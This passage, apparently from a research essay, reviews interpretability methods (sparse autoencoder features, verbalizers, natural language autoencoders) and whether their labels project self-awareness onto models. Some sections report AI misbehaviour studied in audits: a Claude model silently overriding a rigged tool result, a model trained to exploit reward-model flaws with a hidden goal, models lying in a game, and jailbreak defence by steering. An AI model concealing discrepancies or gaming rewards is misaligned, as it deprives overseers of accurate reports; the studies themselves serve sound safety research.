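Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* on features that responded more to step-by-step reasoning than to other text. They took the 100 best candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, found the words that activated each candidate most, and inserted a few of those words into unrelated passages. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates then responded noticeably more, although those figures include features with small effects.

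For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature tracked and then looked for counterexamples. It wrote passages that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not activate it. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This is the closest anyone has come to fully testing our invented feature, and the result is discouraging for labels that name mental processes. But the standard was strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and a search that thorough might find them even for many features with good labels. It would help to know how often a feature for something concrete, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, passes the same test.

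Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect phrase detectors. Suppose that passages of some kind always contain the same cue, which has its own direction in the activations, while everything else they share varies in form and is spread over many other directions. If these directions are all at right angles, a sparsity penalty of λ reduces the strength along each one by λ/2 and removes anything weaker than λ/2. With λ/2 = 0.3, a cue of strength 1 keeps 0.7. If the rest also has a total strength of 1 but is spread over 100 directions, its strength in each is typically only 0.1, so almost all of it is lost. A language model's self-awareness, if it exists, could show up in many different ways, whereas the phrase "I'm a language model" hardly varies. This mathematical model is deliberately simplified and leaves out how SAEs learn their directions.

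Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure how much context a feature uses, without needing any labels or specially written texts. They calculate how strongly a small change to each earlier token would affect the feature's activation, then turn these influences into shares *p*(*t*) that add up to 1. Nonlocality is the entropy of the shares:

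H = −Σ *p*(*t*) · log₂ *p*(*t*)

H is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. The maximum for the study's 128-token passages is 7 bits. A feature for the name "Robert" scored near 0, while one for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0.

A score near zero would count against our label, because it would mean that one word explains the activation. A high score would be less informative, since recognising that a conversation involves a chatbot also takes context. The measure is also noisy for individual features. Lin and colleagues compared features that Ma and colleagues' injection test had classified as token-driven with features it had classified as context-dependent. The context-dependent feature had the higher score in 73% to 84% of pairs. At one layer, the token-driven features averaged 4.19 bits and the context-dependent ones averaged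 4.71, so a score of 4.5 would barely help us tell which kind of feature we had.

### Paraphrases and other languages

If the label is right, the feature should activate on both "I'm a language model, and I know my answers can be wrong" and the paraphrase "Being an AI, I realise I make mistakes". But how many paraphrases can a feature miss before we should doubt its label?

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed 15 activating examples for a feature, without a label, to GPT-4.1-mini and had it write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of these texts that activate it. Among 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the real examples,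 compared with 83% for held-out real examples, so the failures weren't due to badly written texts.

Most features with high scores were therefore fairly sensitive, but about one in 16 missed at least half of the texts it should have caught. The true share may differ, because the team could test only about a fifth of the features they sampled. They excluded rare features and those that often stopped responding when the examples were shortened.

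Leaving out the label helps distinguish a bad feature from a bad label. Suppose texts modelled on our feature's examples activate it 90% of the time, but texts written to fit the label "the model's awareness of itself" activate it only 20% of the time. The feature is reliable, so the label must be at fault. In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automatic label to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

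High sensitivity alone wouldn't show that the label is correct. A model imitating chatbot disclaimers will write more of them, and these fit the label "chatbots describing themselves" equally well.

The best guide for translations is Karne (2026), *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Karne took 300 sentences from news, travel and instructional text and looked for features of Gemma 3 27B that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Karne used only features whose labels, written by Claude Sonnet for Neuronpedia, described meaning rather than spelling or grammar, then checked how often those features failed to respond to other versions of the sentence. Serbian was useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without changing anything else.

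| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "political leaders" failed to activate on a sentence about a Chinese leader only when the sentence was in Serbian Cyrillic. Labels by a Gemini model gave almost the same results, so Karne concluded that the problem lies in the features, not the choice of explainer.

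These figures are a benchmark for our invented feature. If it missed 10% of English paraphrases and 30% of Serbian translations, it would be no worse than the features for athletes and diseases. We could then say that the label overstates the feature's range, but not that the explainer projected. If it missed nearly everything except English sentences containing the words "language model", the label would be wrong. Passing this test would again prove less than failing it, because a feature for chatbot disclaimers could easily work in several languages.

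Karne's results are another reason not to read too much into Ma and colleagues' zero out of 248. If ordinary features miss 7% to 15% of English paraphrases, 30 attempts should produce about two to four misses. The comparison is only rough because Ma and colleagues set a different threshold for a miss.

### Steering the feature

The tests so far show only what activates the feature. To find out what it does, researchers can steer it by raising or lowering its strength while the target model runs.

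If we raise our feature's activation and the target model begins every answer with "As a language model", the obvious explanation is that the feature promotes those words. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports a similar effect, where steering reproduces the self-referential voice that the chat template normally switches on. The paper treats this "disclaimer voice" as a style of speaking rather than a concept or a persona. It would be more interesting if the target got better at identifying facts about its situation, such as which messages it had written, without talking about itself more.

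Li and colleagues ran that kind of test on groups of directions fitted for the purpose, not on SAE features. They took the eight directions per layer that best separated a model's own message from the same text by a user, then changed the message's values along those directions to what the user's version would have had. In all seven setups, the models nearly stopped recognising their own messages, answering "you" with a probability of at most 0.07. The reverse edit made the models claim some messages from users. Changing eight random directions had a smaller effect, and the models still answered at least 93% of unrelated arithmetic questions correctly.

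They also had the models play a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had written a message, though nobody asked the models who wrote it. Where the models could play the game properly, the edits changed their moves in the predicted direction. This is much stronger evidence than a change in vocabulary. To be equally confident in our label, we would need to see that lowering the feature impairs the target's use of information about itself without affecting its other abilities.

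Steering a feature can have the effect its label predicts even when the label is wrong. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features of a DeepSeek model. An earlier method had selected them because their activations on a harmful request changed sharply when the request was wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training. Steering them also helped the model resist such attacks. Of the 25, 21 responded almost exclusively to the first position in the prompt and had a nonlocality of zero, though an explainer might well have labelled all 25 "recognising harmful intent". Steering these 21 raised the rate of successful defence from 51% to 91%. Steering the other four gave a rate of 50%, and steering with a random direction of the same strength as the 21 gave 63%.

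Steering also gives unstable results. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated some of Anthropic's demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B. Basic steering worked, but the outcome depended heavily on the layer, strength and context, and similar features were hard to tell apart. If steering our feature did nothing, we might just have chosen the wrong strength.

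A feature with a class 3 label should also activate when the target does what the label describes. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive while models lied in a game. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", responded reliably. The labels may be accurate for text about deception, but they aren't evidence about what the model is doing.

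### Letting a language model run the tests

Nobody could test millions of features like this by hand, but *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates part of the work. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the target model and checks the result. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text. Finally, it combines the accepted explanations into a label.

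Han and colleagues compared the results with those of Neuronpedia's standard method, also run with GPT-5, on ten random features from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over the 12 layers, the share of new texts that activated the feature when written from its label rose from 0.30 with the standard method to 0.59. Accuracy at predicting activations on existing text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. We'd expect this if the standard labels were often too broad, since ordinary text contains few of the cases that would expose them.

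One Qwen feature had a label about English contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". For a Gemma feature about locks in computer code, SAGE checked that "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate the feature.

The same process could correct "awareness" to "chatbot disclaimers", but only if GPT-5 tested the nurse example. If it tested more chatbot disclaimers instead, the feature would respond and the wrong label would gain support. GPT-5 fills every role in the process, so a self-concept that influenced its first explanation could also influence its choice of tests. Also testing every self-referential label on a fixed set of matched texts would reduce this risk.

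### A network that has learned nothing

A class 3 label about awareness must be wrong if the model's weights are random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and score the labels. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the scores were close to those for trained models. Scores fell to around chance only in a control that used the original, trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

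A random network processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "aware", and an explainer can describe it accurately. The random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Unlike the features of trained networks, they did not become more varied in the deeper layers.

The random network is a useful control for projection. An explainer could label features from both the random and trained networks without being told which were which. The label "the word 'aware'" could be correct for a feature of either network, but "the model's awareness of itself" could not be right for a network that has learned nothing. Every class 3 label of that kind on the random network would therefore be an error, with no need for further tests. If 2% of the random network's features got one, we would know that the explainer writes such labels without justification.

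However, the rate probably wouldn't apply to trained networks. An explainer is most likely to project onto ambiguous features, and a feature that responds to a single word is rarely ambiguous. Partly trained networks might be a better match. Šekrst found no cases of Pythia writing in the first person as an AI at a billion tokens of training, but did find them by 147 billion.

A different control uses a properly trained model and a defective SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and normal ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and normal ones 0.72, which is another reason not to rely on steering alone. A self-referential label for one of these features could still be right,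 because the activations come from a trained model.

Better metrics may eventually solve this. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) includes scores that fall sharply for untrained SAEs and random activations, one of them almost to zero. These scores were developed for image models and need data in which people have marked the concepts. A language version could use passages marked to show who is speaking and whom they are speaking about.

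### Changing only the explainer's self-concept

If our feature fails these tests, we know that the label is unwarranted but not why the explainer chose it. To find out, researchers could fine-tune copies of one explainer so that they differ mainly in what they say about themselves:

- one copy learns to say that it is aware of its own states
- one learns to deny this
- one learns the same number of unrelated statements, for example about rocks
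- one learns the claims of awareness as facts about a fictional ship's computer

The copy trained on rocks shows what fine-tuning does by itself. The ship's computer controls for exposure to the word "aware", since a model that has just read it a thousand times might use it more often, however it describes itself. The researchers could reuse Hao and Ho's training method with new dialogues about awareness. In that method, each model writes the reasoning for its own training examples, which limits how much fine-tuning damages its reasoning.

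All four copies and the original explainer would label the same features from the same passages. These should include about 200 features for which tests have already ruled out a self-referential label, as well as some that deserve one. The labels for both groups would show whether any copy has merely become more or less willing to use self-referential labels. Each copy would need several training runs, since a single run can produce a fluke. The researchers would also have to ask each copy about itself in the labelling conversation, to check that the training had worked there.

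The possible causes of unwarranted labels predict different results:

| Cause | Effect of changing the self-concept | What else should change the labels |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's self-concept | More with claims of awareness than with denials, and more than with the ship's computer | A prompt that gives the explainer another identity |
| Words learned in fine-tuning | An increase, but the ship's computer produces the same one | Training statements that avoid those words |
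| Fine-tuning in general | All four copies shift in the same way, including the one trained on rocks | Using the original explainer |
| Examples taken from chats | None | Examples from novels and letters |
| Wording of the labelling prompt | None | A prompt that never mentions AI |
| Anthropomorphic habits of language | None | Little, and the labels should also appear in a version with no assistant training |

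Suppose the copy that claims awareness gives unwarranted labels to 30 of the 200 features, compared with 12 for the copy that denies it, 27 for the ship's computer copy, and 18 for the rocks copy. Vocabulary could then explain most of the increase over the rocks copy, because the ship's computer copy exceeds it by nine labels and the copy that claims awareness exceeds it by 12. Comparing only the copies that claim and deny awareness would suggest a large effect of self-concept. The denial copy's lower count might also come from vocabulary, and checking that would require a second ship's computer copy, based on a computer that lacks awareness.

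The ship's computer isn't a perfect control either, because a model might apply facts about a fictional AI to itself. Asking the copy about itself would reveal this. The prompt also complicates the test, since it can work by changing the self-concept. Researchers could run every copy with and without a mention of AI in the prompt to see whether the mention affects some copies more than others.

Ambiguous features would make the experiment more sensitive. In the earlier formula for an explainer's prior, suppose training moves the prior on "self-awareness", the wrong label, from 4 to 1 in favour to 4 to 1 against. If the passages favour the right label by 3 to 1, the chance of the wrong one falls from 57% to 8%. If they favour it by 30 to 1, the chance falls only from 12% to about 1%. A random sample of features, most of them about things like punctuation or place names, would probably show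 no effect even if projection were common where it matters.

### Labels with less room for projection

Another approach restricts what an explainer can write. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines a small formal language for labels. A symbol matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color". A lexeme also matches forms such as "colors" and "coloring". A field matches a whole category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". Explainers can combine these components in sequence or limit them to a context, such as "color" in passages about politics.

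With GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, these labels scored about as well as ordinary ones on features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two standard methods.

Every label in this language describes text that should activate the feature. For our invented feature, an explainer would have to write a label such as `[:symbol language model:]` or `[:field AI self-description:]`, and a researcher could test either one directly. The explainer has no proper way to write that the target model is aware of anything, so most class 3 labels should be eliminated.

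An explainer could still project its self-concept through the names it gives fields and contexts, for example by writing `[:field self-awareness:]` for a list of pronouns. The restriction also means that if a feature really did track whether the target was being tested, across prompts with no wording in common, an explainer could use the language to describe the prompts but not what the feature does.

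The strictest option is to drop the explainer, so that its self-concept can't affect the result, and list the tokens on which the feature responds most strongly on average. But someone still has to interpret the list, and a person who reads "I, aware, model, myself" may well think of self-awareness too. Lists also leave out context. For the "can't" feature, the list would show little more than "'t", which fits "don't" and "won't" equally well. If our invented feature responded mainly at the end of a chatbot's disclaimer, its top token might be a full stop.

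## When the explainer is a copy of the model it explains

Verbalizers usually start out as copies of the target model whose activations they describe, which makes projection harder to detect.

Suppose the target reads "I'm a language model, and I know my answers can be wrong", and a verbalizer describes the activation at the end of the sentence as "the model recognising that it is an AI with limits". The activation might encode that recognition, or it might encode only a chatbot's disclaimer, with the verbalizer adding the rest because of what it learned to say about itself. The two models have similar weights and probably the same self-concept, so a true report and a projection could read the same. With an explainer from another company, a researcher could look for descriptions that match the explainer's self-concept but not the target's, but this test doesn't work if the two self-concepts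 are the same.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a verbalizer that learns without labelled activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes versions for three Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and both begin as copies of the target model.

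1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation **h** at one token. They usually take it from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of one token in the prompt, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets of text about it.
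3. The reconstructor reads only those snippets. It is a copy of the target cut off after the layer that **h** came from, with a final step that turns its last activation into a guess, **ĥ**.
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher the closer **ĥ** comes to **h**. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

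FVE = 1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

Here **h̄** is the mean activation, so an FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the snippets to be true, or even to be English. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their FVE went up. To prevent this, the team first trained both parts on ready-made descriptions, which they call the warm start. During reinforcement learning, a penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it learned in the warm start.

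### A warm start on Claude's summaries

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the descriptions for the warm start. It received snippets of text cut off at random points, and the prompt asked it to list what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer then learned to produce Opus's description of each snippet from the activation at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" so that the verbalizer starts near its eventual task.

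They add that it "inevitably introduces unknown biases". To limit these, they used mostly text like that found in pre-training, with about 5% from conversations with earlier Claude models. They argue that the biases may be more benign when a model is only predicting the next word of a web page, because there is no assistant persona for Opus to second-guess. They say they did not study this carefully.

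The reasoning is sensible but incomplete. If Opus had summarised thousands of its predecessors' replies, it would have had to guess what an assistant much like itself was thinking, and could easily have projected its self-concept onto them. That is less likely with a page about Korean history. But auditors mostly want to read activations from chats, where the verbalizer has had the least supervised training and its habits might matter most.

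The team observed that the style of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with bold topic headings, persists from the warm start through the rest of training. A tendency to describe text in terms of what "the model" knows or intends might therefore persist too. The prompt used after the warm start could also encourage this tendency, since it tells the verbalizer that it is an AI researcher studying vectors from a language model.

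Researchers could test this by repeating the warm start with summaries from writers with different self-concepts, including people, and counting the self-referential claims in the finished explanations. They probably couldn't use the reconstruction score to tell which warm start was best. Zhang and Turner, cited in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), found that different starting points gave similar reconstruction accuracy but explanations that differed in plausibility.

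### False claims about the text

NLA explanations often include false details, which researchers call confabulation. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model extract the checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the text. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about specifics, and even the false claims were usually related to the text's subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

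When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, claims that the source text contradicted or did not support became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and in each one more than 75% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example from a Qwen model, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names.

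Yet the explanations were informative. A language model that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The verbalizer conveys the kind of text but makes up much of the detail.

Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the source text doesn't state or imply it, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the claims are false. A correct report of something the model inferred but never wrote down would also count as unsupported. For example, "The model recognises that it is an AI" would often be unsupported even if it were true.

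Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their findings cover only claims about the input text, and that they did not check claims about the model's cognition in this way. Those unchecked claims belong in class 3, and nobody knows how often they are wrong.

One of their case studies shows the difference between the two kinds of claim. Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, then reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations indicated that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate method, which traces how SAE features contribute to an output, supported this. At the token where Claude gave its answer, the explanations also mentioned deception and an awareness of incorrectness. The team took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. That reading is reasonable, but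 the tracing tested only where the number came from, not whether "awareness" was the right word.

The team advises trusting themes over details and trusting claims that recur. This should help with invented names, which change from token to token, but it would work badly for projection, because a verbalizer's self-concept doesn't change between tokens. If that self-concept led the verbalizer to mention an AI's self-awareness throughout a chat, readers following the advice would trust the claim, since it would be a recurring theme.

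### Do shared weights help?

A good reason to use a copy anyway is that a model already has the machinery to use its own activations, so it might describe them better than a different model could. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this the privileged access hypothesis in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several explainers to produce a feature's Neuronpedia label from its direction in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on features they had not seen. The second column below shows how closely the explainers' labels matched Neuronpedia's. The third shows a simulation score for their descriptions of whole activations, a task they had not been trained on. Both scores are out of 100.

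| Explainer | Match with existing labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target did much better than Qwen on whole activations, and better than a 70B Llama model almost nine times its size. But its predecessor did about as well as the target, so the explainer doesn't need exactly the same weights. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are. The 70B result supports this. The 70B model's figures in the table come from a version with a mapping, trained beforehand, that converts the small model's activations into the large one's. When the mapping started out random, the score on whole activations was only 12.6.

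The advantage seems to come from a shared format rather than a shared identity, which is useful for studying projection. The target in this experiment was a base model with no assistant training, and its chat version read the base model's activations almost as well as the base model did. If the reverse also holds, researchers could read a chat model's activations with a verbalizer built from its base model, which should have a much weaker self-concept. Self-referential claims that disappeared after this switch might have been projections.

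Li, Guo and colleagues also trained explainers to predict a model's behaviour. Qwen3 8B had to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if the researchers removed a hint. After training, it was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is the clearest advantage for a model explaining itself, but Qwen may have gained it without examining its copy. A model can assume that a copy is like itself and predict the copy's answer by working out its own. That assumption is correct for a copy, so high accuracy on such tests can't distinguish between reading the copy and projecting onto it.

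The same doubt applies to one of the most impressive NLA results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents describing a fictional Oxford study. The NLA's training text included none of these documents, yet its explanations sometimes named the study, even for general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?" An auditing agent with the NLA could find the root cause of the model's behaviour without access to the model's training data.

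However, the verbalizer began as a copy of that same model, so it had also learned about the study and could have been drawing on its own memory. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned some of the specific biases but not the reward models behind them. Their verbalizers presumably had the same memories, so this difference suggests that the activations mattered. A better check would be to have the verbalizer read activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which wasn't trained on the documents. The team reports that NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they didn't study this carefully either.

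The source of the information might not matter much to an auditor, since the verbalizer and the target had the same memory of the documents. It would matter a great deal for the claim that "the target is aware of X", because a model can have a fact stored in its weights without that fact being active when it answers.

### Verbalizers that answer from their own knowledge

Experiments with two earlier methods suggest that a verbalizer can attribute its own knowledge to the target. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied Patchscopes, which inserts one activation into a copy of the model that has had no extra training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a copy to answer questions about activations from a whole passage.

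They began with a benchmark of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, that earlier work had used to evaluate both methods. They compared each verbalizer with the same model given only the text and the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64%, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only model 64%. On Ministral 8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. So a high score on this benchmark isn't evidence that a verbalizer has learned anything from the activations that it couldn't have got from the text.

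The researchers then trained only the target on biographies of fictional people, with invented countries and foods, so that it knew things the verbalizer didn't. Both methods scored zero on every question about these people. In another set of biographies, the researchers shuffled real-world attributes so that they no longer matched what the people's names suggested. The verbalizer's answers fitted the unshuffled version better, so it was guessing from the names rather than reporting what the target had learned.

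The most relevant test reversed the arrangement, so that the verbalizer had learned the invented biographies and the target hadn't. A faithful reading should therefore have contained none of the invented facts. LIT gave the answer from the invented biography 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes did so 24% to 50% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches may be guesses, but even a guess at an invented country has to come from the verbalizer.

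This result comes closest to demonstrating projection, although it involves facts rather than a self-concept. The verbalizer attributed to the target things that only the verbalizer had learned. The researchers could detect this because they had made the two models different. If both models had learned the biographies, the same behaviour would have counted as success. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that verbalizers did begin to answer correctly once both models had the same training.

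The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and did not include NLAs, which train for much longer on reconstruction. Some evidence also suggests that verbalizers can pick up information that isn't in the text. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". The model answered "Athens" immediately, and their method found the missing link, "Plato", somewhere in its activations. The method succeeded on 91% of 500 such prompts, but a prompt counted as a success if any description from any layer and token contained the name. The copy reading the activations also knows who wrote *The Republic*, so it may have supplied the name itself. The team notes that related verbalizers have recovered secrets that researchers trained into models,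 which is harder to attribute to the verbalizer's own knowledge if it never learned the secret.

### A prior that researchers can read

Pepper and colleagues' method is also the simplest one to analyse. They left the model entirely unchanged and trained a small adapter that prepares an activation before the model reads it:

f(**h**) = α·**h** + **b**

The number α scales the activation, and the bias **b** is a fixed vector that the adapter adds to every activation. The adapter was trained on SAE features and their labels. Without it, the model's loss at predicting the labels was 4.83. Learning α alone reduced the loss to 4.54, and adding **b** reduced it to 1.79. The best version of the adapter, which had some extra parameters, reached 1.62. The bias therefore accounts for (4.54 − 1.79) / (4.83 − 1.62), or about 85%, of the total improvement, even though it is the same for every feature and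 so contains no information about any particular one.

What the bias does contain is a sense of what labels usually look like. To see it in isolation, Pepper and colleagues replaced the activation with zeros and let the model describe nothing. The output depended on the adapter's training labels:

| Training labels, all for Llama 3.1 8B | Description of a vector of zeros |
|---|---|
| Llama Scope's SAE features, trained on the base model | "references to specific locations and their characteristics" |
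| Goodfire's SAE features | "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives" |
| Wikipedia topics | "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin" |

This comes very close to measuring the prior in the earlier formula, P(label), directly, because it shows what the system writes without evidence. The second row is a self-referential label of class 2, though the input contains no AI or any other content. Yet the explainer's self-concept can't account for the difference between the rows, because all three use the same frozen model. Only the training labels changed, and many of Goodfire's mention assistants.

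The prior also affects descriptions of real features, and it dominates when the evidence is weak, as Bayes' rule predicts. One Goodfire feature responds to code that handles events, such as mouse clicks. Its original label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 50 other features share, and only 2% of the texts written to fit that label activated the feature. A trained adapter described the feature as event listeners and callback functions, and 98% to 100% of the texts written to fit its descriptions activated it. But when the activation was turned down, a version of the adapter trained on the same labels in capital letters produced "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE".

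A verbalizer with a large prior can still be useful. On Llama 3.3 70B, 70% of texts written from the adapter's labels activated the feature, compared with 50% of texts written from the labels it was trained on. But because of the prior, researchers should check what a verbalizer writes when given a blank input before they interpret what it writes about a chat. For an NLA, they could feed in zeros, random vectors and the mean activation, and count how many of the explanations mention an AI's awareness or identity.

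### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A prior would do less harm if training corrected it, but Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training for reconstruction doesn't guarantee this. Their example is an explanation with two parts. One part says which apologetic words the activation responds to, such as "unfortunately", and the other describes the activation as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The list of words identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second part is a claim about what the activation does. If that claim has no effect on the reconstruction, training doesn't penalize the verbalizer for including it or for replacing it with a false one.

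The second part might also change the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld say that it then gets credit for moving **ĥ** closer to **h**, not for being true. They compare this to a witness's description, which may be good enough for the police to pick a suspect out of a line-up without establishing what the suspect did.

Their argument applies to self-reference. In "a chatbot's disclaimer, with the model recognising that it is an AI", the first part may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. The second part can survive training if the warm start made it habitual, because the penalty discourages changes in wording that don't improve the reward. It might even increase the reward, because the reconstructor is also a copy of the target, and if it associates disclaimers with self-aware AIs, the phrase could help it reconstruct the activation. Šekrst and Geld point out that the verbalizer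 also has whatever vocabulary of self-report the target acquired in training.

One objection is that true claims seem to matter. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations, removing true ones hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that removing false but relevant claims also hurt more than removing unrelated ones, which is the order we'd expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness. The deleted claims were all about the input, so the experiment didn't test the second kind of clause.

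Steering experiments raise another objection. In one setting, a system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones. The Anthropic team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This independent check shows that the activation was causally involved. Šekrst and Geld accept this but note that the activation need not have been a belief. A representation of the instructions would respond to the edit in the same way.

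A good reconstruction score doesn't seem to be enough to establish that a self-referential claim is true. This doesn't mean that such claims are usually false, and experiments are needed to measure how much they contribute to reconstruction.

### True accounts against close rivals

The nearest experiment, in Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), used an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B and real chatbot conversations. It gave the NLA's own reconstructor two accounts of an activation and checked which one produced a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The true account did better in all 320 comparisons with an account of a different conversation, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with a version of itself that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The 60.2% figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval, 47% to 73%, includes the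 50% expected from guessing.

The geometry explains why one claim makes so little difference. The reconstruction of an unedited explanation already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for angles this small, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

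The false claim therefore increases the reconstruction error by about 0.06 degrees. Lightly rewording a true explanation increases it by 1.78 degrees, almost 30 times as much. Rewording by a model outside the NLA did little damage overall, so the verbalizer and reconstructor don't seem to have developed a private code that would explain the result.

This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument well, but Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original explanation was true, which weakens the test. According to Lek and colleagues, 92.6% of the claims in Anthropic's released NLA for the same Qwen model were unsupported by the source text or contradicted it. If the original explanation contained "trademark" and the conversation was about neither trademarks nor copyright, the reconstructor would have no basis for favoring either version. Such cases would pull the result toward 50%, so an NLA might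 distinguish between two explanations better than this result suggests when one of them is true.

The test also used only false claims that a reader could check against the conversation. Denamganaï calls this the easiest case and leaves open whether results would be better or worse for claims about the model's own processing. A version of the test for self-reference would compare "a chatbot describing its limits" with "the model recognising its own limits", using activations for which other experiments had established the right answer.

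### Attempts to reduce false claims

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the explanation is "horizontal". This is informative because it rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, just as all four do, so the reconstructor's best single prediction does not improve and the verbalizer gets no reward.

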